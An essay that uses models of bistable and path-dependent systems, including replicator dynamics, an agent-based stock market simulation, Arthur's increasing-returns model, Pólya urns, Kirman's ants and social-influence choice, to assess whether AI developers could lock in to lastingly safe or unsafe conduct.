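# Bistable markets and AI developers: can the same start lead to different lasting safety outcomes?

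## Terms needed to judge a claim of path dependence

A process is path dependent if its long-run outcome depends on the order of earlier events, and not only on its rules and parameters. Economists use the term for technologies, industries and institutions that might well have turned out differently. Their standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which became and remained the norm for typewriters. Page (2006) recounts in *Path Dependence* that the concept began with the idea that a small head start or a few chance shocks could change the course of history. People now apply it to nearly any process in which they can point to increasing returns, meaning benefits from a choice that grow as more people make it.

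The question is whether AI developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, could start from nearly the same position and settle into lastingly different safety conduct. A developer can race, which means developing at full speed, or pace, which means holding capability to a rate that safety work can match. Prices in some simulated markets show a similar split. *Bimodal Dynamics of the Artificial Limit Order Book Stock Exchange with Autonomous Traders* (Steinbacher, Steinbacher and Steinbacher, 2025) reports 50 runs of an artificial stock market from identical conditions, of which 22 ended at a positive price and 28 at zero. The market is an agent-based model, a simulation in which many separate agents follow rules and their interactions produce the overall result.

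Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that small differences may decide which stable arrangement people, institutions and AI systems settle into after a deployment, and that leaving a bad arrangement may be hard or impossible. They rely on threshold models from sociology and economics for this claim, which makes it a reasonable hypothesis. Testing it requires more precise terms than "small differences" and "settle".

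### A model with one variable

Let x be the share of actors who behave safely, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). This is the state variable, the quantity whose course one follows. Suppose it changes according to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − a)

The left side is the speed at which the share rises or falls. On the right, x(1 − x) reflects imitation. Actors copy others who do better, and copying changes nothing once everyone behaves alike. The last factor, x − a, is the advantage of safe over unsafe conduct. It is negative when few others are safe and positive when many are. This is positive feedback, where an action becomes more attractive as more others take it.

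The equation is a special case of the replicator equation, the basic tool of evolutionary game theory, which Traulsen and Hauert (2008) set out in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*. Setting a = 0.4 means that safe conduct earns 0.6 more than unsafe conduct if everyone else is safe, and 0.4 less if nobody else is. These payoffs are an assumption, and real developers may not face payoffs of this shape.

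Two starting shares that differ by only two percentage points can end up nearly 100 points apart. At x = 0.39 the speed is 0.39 × 0.61 × (−0.01), or about −0.0024, so the share falls. As it falls, safe conduct becomes less attractive, and the share falls faster. It reaches 0.30 after about 10 units of time and is below 0.01 by about time 24. At x = 0.41 the speed is about +0.0024, and the same process runs in the other direction. The share passes 0.50 after about 9 units and 0.99 after about 22.

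In this example, the ends, 0 and 1, are stable outcomes, meaning that the system returns to them after a small disturbance. Each has a basin of attraction, which is the set of starting states from which the system moves to it. The boundary between the basins, here 0.4, is the tipping point, which some papers call the separatrix. Bistability means that two stable outcomes exist under the same rules and parameters.

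Many two-strategy games are not bistable. If a is below 0, safe conduct gives the higher payoff even to an actor who is alone in it, and every mixed start ends safe. If a is above 1, every mixed start ends unsafe. Traulsen and Hauert call both cases dominance. They also describe coexistence, in which each strategy does better when it is rare and the population settles at a stable mixture. Under dominance or coexistence, a small early difference does not last. So anyone who claims that early differences will decide how safely developers behave is also claiming that the payoffs fall in the bistable range.

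### Adding noise

At exactly 0.40, the equation gives a speed of zero, so the share would stay there forever. In a real group of actors it would not, because of noise, which is random variation in the actors' choices or circumstances. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* (Traulsen, Pacheco and Imhof, 2006) adds noise to the equation as continual random changes to the share. When actors meet in pairs and copy one another, the variance of these changes per unit of time is x(1 − x)/N, where x is the share and N is the number of actors, so small groups are noisier than large ones.

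They also derive the chance that a start at x ends with everyone at 1, the safe end. With the numbers used here, this chance is very nearly the area to the left of x under a bell curve centred on the tipping point, with standard deviation 1/√(2N).

| Start | Safe end with N = 100 | Safe end with N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | about 44% | about 8% |
| 0.40 | about 50% | about 50% |
| 0.41 | about 56% | about 92% |

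In both columns, a start at exactly 0.40 is equally likely to lead to either outcome under the same rules. Starting at 0.41 instead of 0.39 largely determines the outcome among 10,000 actors but barely changes the odds among 100. The claim that small early differences decide the outcome is therefore as much about the size of the noise as about the start.

The formula assumes a large population, so it should not be applied to leading AI developers, who number far fewer than 100. With five developers of equal weight, the share can only be a multiple of 0.2 and cannot start at 0.39. The smallest possible early difference is one company's decision, which moves the share by a fifth.

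### Why two runs end apart

Suppose two industries look alike at first, but years later one is safe and the other is not. The cause may be a small difference in where they started. If one began at 0.39 and the other at 0.41, someone who measured precisely enough could have predicted both outcomes.

The difference in outcomes may come from noise. Both cases began at 0.40, and a rerun could have swapped their outcomes. Showing this requires many runs from the same start, which is possible in a simulation but not with historical data.

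Different outcomes may also come from different rules or parameters. Suppose both industries start at 0.41, but one has a tipping point of 0.40 and the other 0.42, perhaps because their regulators differ. The first climbs to 1 and the second sinks to 0. An observer who sees only the two courses could not tell this from the effect of a small early difference, yet either industry would have ended where the other did under the other's rules. This is the least interesting explanation, and the first to rule out when comparing real companies or countries.

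Parameters can also change while the process runs, and the speed of the change can affect the outcome. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, sort abrupt changes in the climate into those that follow when a parameter passes a critical value, those that noise causes, and those that occur because an input changes too fast for the system to keep up. The small model can show an effect similar to the third. Suppose the share starts at x = 0.45 and a rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If the rise takes 100 units of time, the share stays above a and ends at 1. If the rise is sudden, the share is left below the tipping point and ends at 0. Both runs have the same start and the same final rules.

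In a chaotic system, two paths that start almost identically diverge and keep fluctuating without settling. The one-variable equation cannot behave this way because x can only rise, fall or stay constant, though Traulsen and Hauert note that replicator equations with more strategies can. People often confuse chaos with path dependence. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David (2000) calls the link incorrect because path dependence belongs to random processes and chaos to deterministic ones. The stock market runs settled, so Steinbacher and colleagues describe them as showing bistability under noise rather than typical chaos.

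The definition of path dependence mentions "order" because the same events can lead to different outcomes when their order changes. Suppose the share starts at 0.41 and gets two pushes, one down by 0.02 and one up by 0.02, ten units of time apart. If the downward push comes first, the share drops to 0.39 and slides to about 0.30. The upward push then lifts it only to 0.32, and it ends at 0. If the upward push comes first, the share rises to 0.43 and climbs to about 0.74, and the later downward push does not stop it from reaching 1. Page (2005) insists on this point in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* and uses a separate name, the pun "phat dependence", for processes in which the set of past events matters but their order does not.

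### How long an outcome lasts

Page also argues that history can matter at every moment and still not matter in the long run. His argument rests on the ergodic theorem, by which a process with finitely many states and fixed rules has the same long-run distribution over outcomes wherever it starts, provided it can get from any state to any other, however improbable the route.

The theorem does not apply to a finite group of pure imitators. Once everyone is unsafe, there is nobody safe left to copy, so the safe share stays at 0. Likewise, the share stays at 1 once everyone is safe. These are absorbing states, which the system cannot leave. A process with two absorbing states is path dependent in David's strict sense.

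But real actors do more than imitate, so we also let each one switch conduct at random, at a rate of 0.01 per unit of time. *Spatial effect on stochastic dynamics of bistable evolutionary games*, a 2014 paper, describes how small mutation rates shift the three resting points slightly. Here, the stable points move from 0 and 1 to about 0.026 and 0.983, and the tipping point moves from 0.40 to about 0.391. These shifts are small, but the change matters in principle because neither end is absorbing any more. Given unlimited time, noise will carry a finite group from one end to the other and back, and the theorem applies.

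A metastable state lasts a long time, but noise eventually moves the system out of it. *Quantifying combined rate- and noise-induced transitions in a multiscale system* (2026) describes the simplest case as a system with several stable outcomes plus noise, which is the model above. Whether an outcome counts as lasting depends on how long the system stays there compared with the period one cares about. If an unsafe industry would take three centuries on average to recover by chance, the outcome is lasting for practical purposes, but if it would take eighteen months, calling it lasting is an exaggeration.

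From here on, lock-in means a path-dependent outcome that has become too costly or too improbable to leave over the period of interest. David uses the word a little differently, to mean a system's entry into a basin of attraction from which only an outside force or shock can free it. He notes that a system can lock in to a good outcome as easily as to a bad one, and that lock-in can end when outside events destroy the old stable outcome. Both points hold under either definition. The first implies that developers could in principle lock in to safety. His example of the second is American telecommunications, where microwave transmission undermined the regulatory regime from the 1950s on and the break-up of AT&T followed.

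Hysteresis means that an outcome persists after the condition that produced it has been reversed. Suppose an industry is near x = 1 with a = 0.4, and fiercer competition then raises a above 1. Safe conduct is no longer advantageous under any circumstances, and the share falls towards 0. If the extra competition is removed and a returns to 0.4, the share stays low because it is below the tipping point. A regulator who only undoes the original mistake may therefore see no recovery. Restoring safe conduct through incentives alone would require pushing a below 0, where it is advantageous even for a lone actor. The collapse thus begins at a = 1 and the recovery at a = 0. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (2026) describes this gap between the forward and backward thresholds as a defining signature of bistable systems and a central difficulty in restoring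 damaged ecosystems.

### Three levels of outcome

So far x has been "the share of actors behaving safely", but the actors have not been specified. At least three quantities could count as a safety-relevant outcome.

A single developer's conduct can be measured, for example, by the fraction of its planned safety tests that it completes before each release. Feedback inside the company could make this conduct bistable. If safety staff quit after a rushed release, fewer people remain to oppose the next one.

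A claim of path dependence can also be about the whole industry's conduct, meaning the share of developers that behave safely. This share can hold steady even if no single company's conduct does. For example, if five of ten developers are safe, and each year one safe company turns careless while one careless company reforms, the share stays at one half. Anyone making such a claim also needs to state how companies are weighted, because four safe developers out of five are 80% of the companies but might have a third of the computing power.

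The last is the behaviour of populations of AI agents (AI systems that act with some independence and respond to one another). Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that such populations carry risks distinct from those of single systems. Agents that faithfully serve different clients can still end in conflict if the clients' interests diverge, and errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound across a network. Hammond and colleagues also warn of dynamics such as feedback loops, cycles, chaos and phase transitions (abrupt changes in the whole group's behaviour), so two stable outcomes are only one possibility among several.

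A claim of path dependence has to name its state variable before anyone can check it, because evidence at one level does not automatically apply to another. Trivedi and colleagues' claim concerns deployed AI systems together with the people and institutions around them, which is closest to the level of agent populations. It could be entirely right and still leave open whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could drift into lasting carelessness.

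Judging the claim about developers requires establishing what the market simulation found, what feedback produced the result, how large a push changes the outcome, and how long the outcome lasts. The next step is to examine experiments with people and AI agents, models of AI races, and the developers' own record. The last is to identify where the comparison between traders and developers does not hold.

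## The market simulation in which identical starts ended differently

The artificial stock market of Steinbacher and colleagues has 10,000 traders, one stock and a fixed amount of money. Each trader starts with 20 shares and 174.4 units of money, and the price starts at 10. Traders may not borrow, and they may not sell shares they do not own (short selling). Money earns no interest, so wealth changes only through trades and price movements.

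In every period, each trader expects the next price to be the current price times (1 + Δ), where Δ is a random number between −0.15 and 0.15, with every value equally likely. A trader who expects a rise submits a bid (an offer to buy), and one who expects a fall submits an ask (an offer to sell). The draws are independent, so a trader's expectation does not depend on price trends, news or what other traders think. Economists call these zero-intelligence traders. Steinbacher and colleagues derive the rule from a problem of maximising expected wealth, but they leave out risk, so each trader is in effect equally likely to bid or ask.

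The bids and asks go into a limit order book, a list of offers and their prices. The program pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, settles the trade at the midpoint, and repeats this until no remaining bid is as high as a remaining ask. It then discards the leftover orders. The price of the last trade becomes the closing price, which every trader sees before the next period.

For the expected price change, Steinbacher and colleagues give an approximate formula:

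expected change ≈ (σ/2) × P × (1/(N_A + 1) − 1/(N_B + 1))

Here P is the current price, σ is 0.15, N_A is the number of sellers and N_B the number of buyers. When buyers outnumber sellers, the bracket is positive and the price tends to rise. (The sentence after the formula in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

The formula indicates the direction of a price change but not its size. If traders bid and ask at the prices they expect, it gives the average price change at the first trade of a period, between the most optimistic buyer and the most pessimistic seller. The closing price, set by the last trade, changes far more. At a price of 6, with 5,050 buyers and 4,950 sellers who each trade one share, the formula gives a rise of about 0.000002, while the last trade would settle about 0.009 above the starting price. The typical change per period in the simulated data is about 0.008.

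### Twenty-eight collapses in fifty runs

Each of the 50 runs lasted 5,000 periods. The 22 that kept a positive price ended between 5.37 and 6.62, with an average of 5.96, and the other 28 ended at zero. No run ended between zero and 5.37, so the result looks like two outcomes rather than one wide spread of prices.

All the prices fell at first. Steinbacher and colleagues compared the runs that eventually survived with those that eventually collapsed, period by period, and the two groups became statistically distinguishable at about period 650 to 700. That date is approximate because the two tests gave p-values of 0.027 and 0.040 at period 650, and a test repeated over thousands of periods will produce some values that low by chance. The first collapsing run reached zero in period 2,117 and the last in period 4,607, with a median of about 2,870.

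Fifty runs are enough to show that both endings occur, but not to estimate precisely how likely each one is. The observed collapse rate is 56%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 69%, so collapse could be the less likely ending. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points either side would take about 1,050 runs. Having too few runs is a common weakness in the field. Vandin, Giachini and colleagues (2021), in *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models*, cite a survey of 55 agent-based models in management journals, most of which fell short of acceptable statistical quality, mainly for this reason.

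### What the random draws do

Steinbacher and colleagues describe the bistability as "not a result of randomness but an emergent property of micro-level trading rules", but they also write that small random variations push the runs into different basins. Both statements can be true because the rules determine which endings are possible, while the noise determines which of them a given run reaches.

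The 50 runs share their starting endowments but not their random draws. If they shared the draws too, all 50 would be identical. Turning off the noise would not isolate the effect of the rules, because with σ at zero every trader expects the current price to continue, so nobody bids or asks and the price never moves from 10.

The simulation does not test whether one small early event can decide the outcome. The runs start identically and diverge because of random draws that continue throughout, with 10,000 per period and 50 million per run. Each run had used more than six million draws before the two groups could be told apart. An easy way to test the effect of a single event would be to change only one trader's first draw, keep all the others fixed, and see whether the market ends differently.

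### Why a low price should keep falling

Zero is an absorbing state because every expectation is a multiple of the current price. When the price is zero, everyone expects zero, so nobody has a reason to trade and the price cannot move again.

How the price reaches zero is harder to explain. A price that falls by less than 15% per period never reaches exactly zero, so the program must round a tiny price down to zero. In one analysis, Steinbacher and colleagues count a run as having reached zero once its price is below a small threshold. Until the price is exactly zero, traders still disagree about it in percentage terms, and it could in principle recover.

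While the price is above zero, it falls on average, even though bids exceed asks by about 120 per period on average. By the formula, that excess of bids should raise the price. Buyers should outnumber sellers when the price is low, because hardly anybody is too poor to buy and some traders have no shares left to sell. At a price of 1, the average trader can afford 174 more shares. The order book may include bids from traders who turn out to be unable to pay, but that is a guess. Steinbacher and colleagues attribute the general drift of the price to the ratio of money to shares, but they do not trace the feedback that pushes a low price lower.

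The feedback may come from the economics of the model or from a detail of the code. A companion paper, *The Impact of Sequential versus Parallel Clearing Mechanisms in Agent-Based Simulations* (Steinbacher, Steinbacher and Steinbacher, 2025), gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. It simulated the same kind of traders with five stocks, A to E, that started out identical. When the program settled the five order books one after another, stock A always ended with the highest price and E with the lowest, because traders had already spent money on A by the time the program reached E. The final prices had a standard deviation of 3.19. When the program handled the books in parallel, the standard deviation fell to 0.24, while the average price stayed near 17.

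That particular fault cannot occur in a market with one stock, but an independent reimplementation would be more useful than another statistical test on the same 50 runs.

### The estimated tipping price

Steinbacher and colleagues put the tipping point between the two basins at a price between 3.54 and 3.73. They used three methods, each using the prices of all runs at a chosen moment. The first finds the price halfway through the simulation that best separates the runs that later collapsed from those that survived, which gives 3.665. The second also penalises errors by their distance from the boundary and gives 3.733. The third in effect takes the median price, which is 3.54. Since 28 of the 50 runs collapsed, the median will tend to fall among the runs whose prices are already falling.

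These figures describe where the two groups were at one moment. In the one-variable model, a tipping point is a price from which a run is equally likely to go either way, whenever it reaches that price. A price of 3.7 does not meet that definition. Every run started at 10, which is far above 3.7 and above the lasting positive price of 5.96. In a one-variable market, a run starting at 10 would be safely inside the positive basin, but more than half of these runs collapsed.

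A second analysis in the paper shows the same difficulty. Steinbacher and colleagues fitted an equation that uses the current price and the period to predict whether a run will survive. In period 700, it gives even odds at a price of 5.88, almost exactly the price at which the survivors later settled. The even-odds price falls to about 4.0 in period 2,500 and 1.5 in period 5,000. At the start, when the price is 10, the equation gives a run a 98% chance of survival, but the true figure was 44%.

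So two markets with the same price can have different prospects, probably because the traders' holdings differ. Everyone starts with the same money and shares, but thousands of random trades leave some traders without shares and others without money. The full state of the market is the price together with the money and shares held by each of the 10,000 traders. To locate the boundary directly, one would start many runs from each chosen combination of price and holdings, and count how many collapse.

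### How long the positive price would last

At period 2,000, no price was at zero, though some were falling. Researchers who stopped there could have reported a slow decline or a market with a wide range of prices. Stopping at period 5,000 may also miss later changes.

Steinbacher and colleagues call the positive price stable in some passages and metastable in others. The distinction matters more here than in most models because a price that reaches zero stays there. In principle, a long enough streak of bad luck can take any positive price to zero. If so, every run would end at zero given unlimited time, some later than others, and the market would not be path dependent in the strict sense.

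Some evidence suggests that the positive price lasts well beyond period 5,000. The collapsing runs took many hundreds of periods to fall, so a survivor that had begun to collapse late would probably have a price of 2 or 4 at the end, and none does. The survivors' prices also pass a standard test for fluctuating around a constant level, but a metastable price would pass it too until it collapsed.

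Twenty-two surviving markets are too few to show whether the positive price is permanent. Suppose a market that has settled at the positive price leaves it once in 50,000 periods on average. Each survivor then has about a 6% chance of leaving during any 3,000 periods, and there is about a 27% chance that all 22 stay. The data are therefore compatible with this rate, even though it would leave fewer than 2% of such markets with a positive price after 200,000 periods.

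The paper's estimate of how often the market changes state is not usable for this purpose. It comes from a hidden Markov model, which sorts the periods into a fixed number of unobserved states and estimates the chance of moving between them. The estimated chance of leaving the positive state is 0.00092 per period. At that rate only about 1% of runs would survive 5,000 periods, but 44% did. The model also gives a 0.0028 chance per period of leaving zero, which is impossible if zero is absorbing. Steinbacher and colleagues read the model's average price change of −0.0019 in the positive state as a tendency towards zero. But all 50 runs started at 10 and ended at either zero or about 6, and dividing those falls by the total time the runs spent above zero also gives −0.0019. The average therefore reflects the falls from the starting price and is no sign that the surviving runs were still drifting.

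Other simulations have misled people in the same way. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod modelled 20 agents who could gain by breaking a norm, punish those who broke it, and punish those who failed to punish. He ran the model five times for 100 generations, and the norm held each time. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm almost always held after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it usually collapsed in the long run.

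They traced this to how rare violations become once nearly everybody complies. An agent who would not punish violations is then hardly ever caught, so willingness to punish can decline without any visible effect until a few agents break the norm, nobody responds, and compliance breaks down. This is worrying for safety norms because one would see a long record of good conduct while willingness to punish was declining.

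Even very long simulation runs can be too short to show the lasting outcome. Vandin and colleagues re-examined a simulated betting market in which three agents with different beliefs wager repeatedly on the same kind of event. The original study ran 100,000 steps, discarded the first 90,000 to remove the influence of the start, and found conditions under which all three agents kept some of the wealth. A later mathematical proof showed that at most two can keep any in the long run, so discarding 90,000 steps had not been enough. No such proof exists for the simulated stock market, but continuing the 22 surviving runs for another 100,000 periods and counting the collapses would be a good substitute.

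### One amount of money

All 50 runs use 174.4 units of money per trader. Steinbacher and colleagues report that every run ends at zero below some lower limit of money per trader, that every run keeps a positive price above some upper limit, and that both endings occur in between. They examine one point in that band and do not give its width, which is perhaps the most important missing number for anyone who wants to apply the result to another setting. The width determines whether two outcomes are a normal feature of this kind of trading or occur only in a finely adjusted market.

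Axelrod's model shows how much can depend on such choices. When Galan and Izquierdo divided the cost and the penalty of second-order punishment by ten, the norm collapsed quickly. When they raised the gain from breaking the norm from 3 to 10, it held in almost all runs, which is the opposite of what most people would guess. (More violations meant more chances to catch those who did not punish.)

There is also little basis for naming the type of bifurcation, meaning how the set of stable outcomes changes as a parameter changes, without a sweep over the amount of money. Steinbacher and colleagues say that the market resembles a supercritical pitchfork, in which one stable outcome gives way to two new ones, one on either side of it, that persist as the parameter rises further. But their description of the market fits hysteresis, with two stable outcomes inside a band of money amounts and one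 on each side of the band. Zero is a resting point at any amount of money, and above the band's upper limit only the positive outcome is stable. If the market does have hysteresis, adding money after a collapse would not restore the price until the amount passed the upper limit, and perhaps not even then, because a price of exactly zero cannot move.

The evidence for chaos is weaker still. It rests largely on the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearly identical paths separate, which is positive in a chaotic system. The paper's averages are positive but tiny, and some runs have negative values. Noise also drives neighbouring paths apart, so a small positive estimate from noisy data does not prove chaos. The estimates also depend on the time delay that the analyst chooses when preparing the data. For the surviving runs, raising the delay from 50 periods to 500 makes the lowest,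 average and highest estimates all ten times smaller, but a real property of the market should not change with the analyst's choice of delay. Steinbacher and colleagues concede that the exponents are not conclusive.

### What the traders do not do

The main finding holds despite these objections. After 5,000 periods, identical agents with identical endowments, following one simple rule and subject to no outside shock, ended up in two clearly separate conditions. Finding two industries in different conditions therefore doesn't prove that their companies differed from the start.

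The finding's relevance to AI developers depends on the mechanism behind it. The traders in this market do not imitate, learn or plan. Each is as likely to expect a rise as a fall, whatever the other 9,999 are doing, and they affect one another only through the price and through who is left holding money and shares. The usual argument about developers is that racing becomes more attractive to one company as its rivals race, which requires companies to watch and respond to each other. This model lacks that kind of feedback, which is present in models of imitation and increasing returns.

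## Which feedbacks give a market two stable outcomes

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) presents the best-known model of a market that can end in either of two ways. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), sets out the details. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks a technology and keeps it. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, naturally prefer B. Both types also value a technology more the more people already use it, perhaps because experience has improved it.

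Suppose the private preference is worth 4.5 and each earlier user adds 1. While neither technology leads by more than four users, all buyers follow their private preference, and each purchase moves A's lead up or down by one, as if by coin toss. Once A leads by five, an S-type gains 5 from A's larger following and gives up only 4.5, so she buys A. So does everyone after her, and the lead can only grow. Likewise, once B leads by five, everyone buys B.

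The order in which buyers arrive can decide the result. Suppose there are ten buyers, five of each type. If the R-types come first, A leads by five when the first S-type arrives, and A gets all ten. If the S-types come first, B gets all ten. If the types alternate, each technology gets five, and either could still win the market.

From an even start, lock-in takes 25 buyers on average, and each technology wins half the time. A head start of one user raises A's chance to 60%, and a head start of three raises it to 80%. Loyalty counts too. If R-types value A by 9.5 instead of 4.5, B needs a lead of ten to win them over while A still needs only five, and A's chance from an even start is two in three. (The working paper prints this probability the wrong way round, as does *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an account of the model as a random walk.)

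A subsidy that would decide which product wins if offered at the start can have no effect later. A payment of 10 to everyone who buys A would persuade the first S-type to buy it. Once B leads by 50, even an R-type would forgo 45.5 by buying A, so the same payment would change nobody's choice.

Any increasing return, however small, ends in lock-in if the supply of buyers is unlimited and benefits keep rising, but real markets meet neither condition. If each earlier user adds only 0.1 to a technology's value, the technology needs a lead of 46 users to lock in. Reaching that lead takes about 2,100 buyers on average, and a market with 500 buyers has a 92% chance of never reaching it. If benefits level off so that the gain from other users never exceeds 4, that gain cannot outweigh a preference worth 4.5, and the two technologies share the market indefinitely, a case Arthur allows for. Supporting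 a claim of lock-in therefore requires an estimate of how large the benefits from other users become, as well as evidence that they exist.

### How steep the feedback has to be

Arthur's model is based on a family of random processes that mathematicians describe with coloured balls. The basic version, the Pólya urn, starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3 (*History Matters*). After a second red, it rises to 3/4.

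Early draws matter most because the urn is still small. If the first draw is red, it raises the red share by 17 percentage points, from 50% to 67%. The hundredth draw, from an urn that is about evenly split, changes the share by half a percentage point. Red has a 75% chance of holding the majority in the long run if the first draw is red, and an 87.5% chance if the first two are red.

The Pólya urn, however, has many possible outcomes rather than two. *Non-Linear Urn Processes* (Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1987) recounts Pólya's proof that the share of each colour always settles, but can settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, with every value equally likely. None of these shares is stable, because if somebody adds extra red balls, the share stays, on average, at its new level. Page points out that the order of the draws doesn't matter, since only the number of each colour affects what comes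 next. Early accidents can therefore permanently affect a market that has no tipping point.

What decides the matter is how the chance of adding a red ball compares with the red share already in the urn. When the chance is higher than the share, the share tends to rise, and when it is lower, the share tends to fall. Four rules for choosing the next ball give these chances:

| Rule for the next ball | Red share 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Long-run red share |
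|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of one drawn ball | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | anywhere from 0 to 100% |
| Majority colour of three drawn balls | 10% | 35% | 65% | 90% | 0 or 100% |
| Odds set by the square root of each colour's number | 33% | 45% | 55% | 67% | 50% |
| Opposite colour to one drawn ball | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 50% |

The majority rule gives two stable outcomes. When the red share is below one half, the chance that the next ball is red is lower than that share, so the share tends to fall, and above one half it tends to rise. Arthur and colleagues derive the rule from a chemical reaction in which a molecule takes the form of whichever product it meets twice first. For a large urn, the chance minus the share is 2x(1 − x)(x − 0.5), where x is the red share. This is twice the right-hand side of the one-variable equation dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − a), with the tipping point a at 0.5.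 Unlike in that equation, the movement slows as the urn fills, because each new ball changes the share less.

The square-root rule shows that increasing returns do not always lead to lock-in. A colour with more balls is more likely to get the next one, so the feedback is positive, but it is too weak to preserve a lead. When red has 80% of the balls, it gets only 67% of new ones, so its share falls. Every starting mix leads to an even split.

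*Balls and Bins Models with Feedback* describes how sharply the result changes with the strength of the feedback. Each side's chance of getting the next ball is proportional to the number of balls it already has, raised to a power p that sets the strength of the feedback. At p = 1 this is the Pólya urn, and at any power above 1 one side ends up with nearly all the balls. At p = 2, the paper's formula implies a 54% chance that one side gets every ball thrown.

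A little mobility can also remove the lasting effect of early history. Arthur and colleagues imagine an industry that grows as existing firms spin off new ones. If each new firm stays in its parent's region, the process is a Pólya urn, and the regions can end with any shares. If some new firms from each region move to every other region, the shares converge to one predetermined pattern. With two regions and one in ten new firms moving to the other region, that pattern is an even split, although a region with more firms still gains more new ones.

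### Recruitment without lock-in

In both the urn model and Arthur's model, choices are permanent. Letting actors reconsider can change the result completely. Entomologists had noticed that ants with two identical food sources crowd at one for a while and then switch to the other. Kirman's *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment* (1993) proposed a simple explanation and applied it to people choosing between restaurants and to herding in financial markets.

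At each step, one randomly chosen ant may switch sources on its own, with a small probability ε. It may also meet another ant at random, and if that ant feeds at the other source, it follows with probability c. The ants crowd at one source or the other when

ε < c/(N − 1)

where N is the number of ants. This follows from Kirman's transition probabilities, and *Minimal Agent Based Model for Financial Markets I* (2008) gives essentially the same condition: independent switching relative to recruitment, multiplied by the population size, must be below 1.

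With 101 ants and c = 0.5, the limit is ε = 0.005. If ε is 0.001, more than 90% of the ants are at one source about two thirds of the time. With 1,001 ants the limit drops to 0.0005, so a colony with the same ε and c spreads over both sources. With five ants the limit is 0.125, so a small group crowds onto one source easily.

Larger groups herd less because recruitment in this model has no direction. When an ant from A meets an ant from B, either is equally likely to convert the other, so recruitment changes the share at random without pushing it towards either end on average. Independent switching, by contrast, always pushes the share towards an even split. The crowds therefore come from noise, which averages out in large groups. There is no tipping point between the crowds and no force that restores them.

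The conclusion depends on how ants influence each other. If all the ants at the other food source influence an ant at once, rather than one at a time as it meets them, recruitment grows with the colony and crowding can persist at any colony size. *Control of the socio-economic systems using herding interactions* (2013) notes that both forms are in use, that the choice depends on how one interprets the model, and that their large-scale behaviour is essentially different. Anyone who applies Kirman's model to an industry therefore has to specify in which of these two ways the companies influence each other.

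In either form, the crowd keeps moving from one source to the other as long as ants switch on their own. Moran, Fosset and colleagues (2020), in *Schrödinger's ants*, stress that no division of the ants is an equilibrium, because the colony keeps returning to all of them. They also calculate that the effect of the starting division fades over a time of 1/(2ε), counted in turns per ant. This time does not depend on recruitment, so stronger recruitment makes the crowds denser but does not make them last longer.

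With ε = 0.001, the forgetting time is 500 turns. A source that starts with every ant has 68% of them on average after 500 turns and 52% after 1,500. Crowding from an even split takes only about 70 turns. If many runs started from an even split and stopped after 200 turns, most would end with a crowded colony, about half at each source. A histogram of the results would have two peaks, as the final prices in the Steinbacher simulation do, but neither peak would be a lock-in, because the crowds are metastable and become absorbing only at ε = 0.

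### Choice under social influence

Two crowds are much more robust when people actually prefer to do what most others do. The economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf built a model of this kind. Everyone chooses between two options, +1 and −1, and m is the average choice, so m = 1 means that everyone picks +1 and m = 0 means an even split. A person's reason to pick +1 has a private part, h, which is the same for everyone, and a social part, J × m, which grows with the majority. Individual tastes add noise, and β measures how small that noise is. In a large group the average choice settles where

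m = tanh(β(h + Jm))

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 at zero.

Suppose first that h = 0, so neither option has a private advantage. At βJ = 0.8, only m = 0 solves the equation, because people follow each other too weakly to sustain a majority. If the average starts at 0.5 and everyone responds to it, the average falls to tanh(0.4), or 0.38, then to 0.29, and keeps shrinking toward zero.

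At βJ = 1.5, an even split still solves the equation, but it is now unstable. A small majority, m = 0.1, grows to 0.15 in the next round, 0.58 after five rounds and 0.85 after ten, and settles at 0.86. Starting from −0.1 leads to −0.86. So either 93% or 7% of the group ends up picking +1, and a slight initial majority determines which.

There are two stable outcomes when βJ is above 1, because a small increase in the majority then causes a larger one in the next round. The test has the same form as the one for the urns, where the chance of adding red had to rise faster than the red share. Because β and J are multiplied together, doubling the noise has the same effect as halving the social pressure. Evidence that companies imitate one another is therefore not enough to show that a market has two stable outcomes. One also needs to know how much their decisions vary for reasons of their own.

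A finite group with these preferences can still switch sides by chance, so the outcomes are, strictly speaking, metastable. They differ from the crowds in Kirman's model because the average response pushes the group back when it drifts away from an outcome. A larger group has less noise and so stays near one outcome for longer, whereas Kirman's crowds break up as the group grows. Varying the number of actors in a simulation is therefore an easy way to tell which mechanism is operating.

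A small outside advantage can also eliminate one of the two outcomes. With βJ still at 1.5 and βh at 0.1 in favour of +1, both outcomes survive, at about 95% and 10% choosing +1, but the tipping point falls from 50% to 40%. When βh exceeds 0.21, the lower outcome disappears, and every start leads to a large majority for +1. Without social influence, an advantage of that size would raise the share choosing +1 only from 50% to 60%. The advantage doesn't have to last, because of hysteresis: once the market has moved to the high outcome, it keeps a large majority for +1 even after the advantage is removed.

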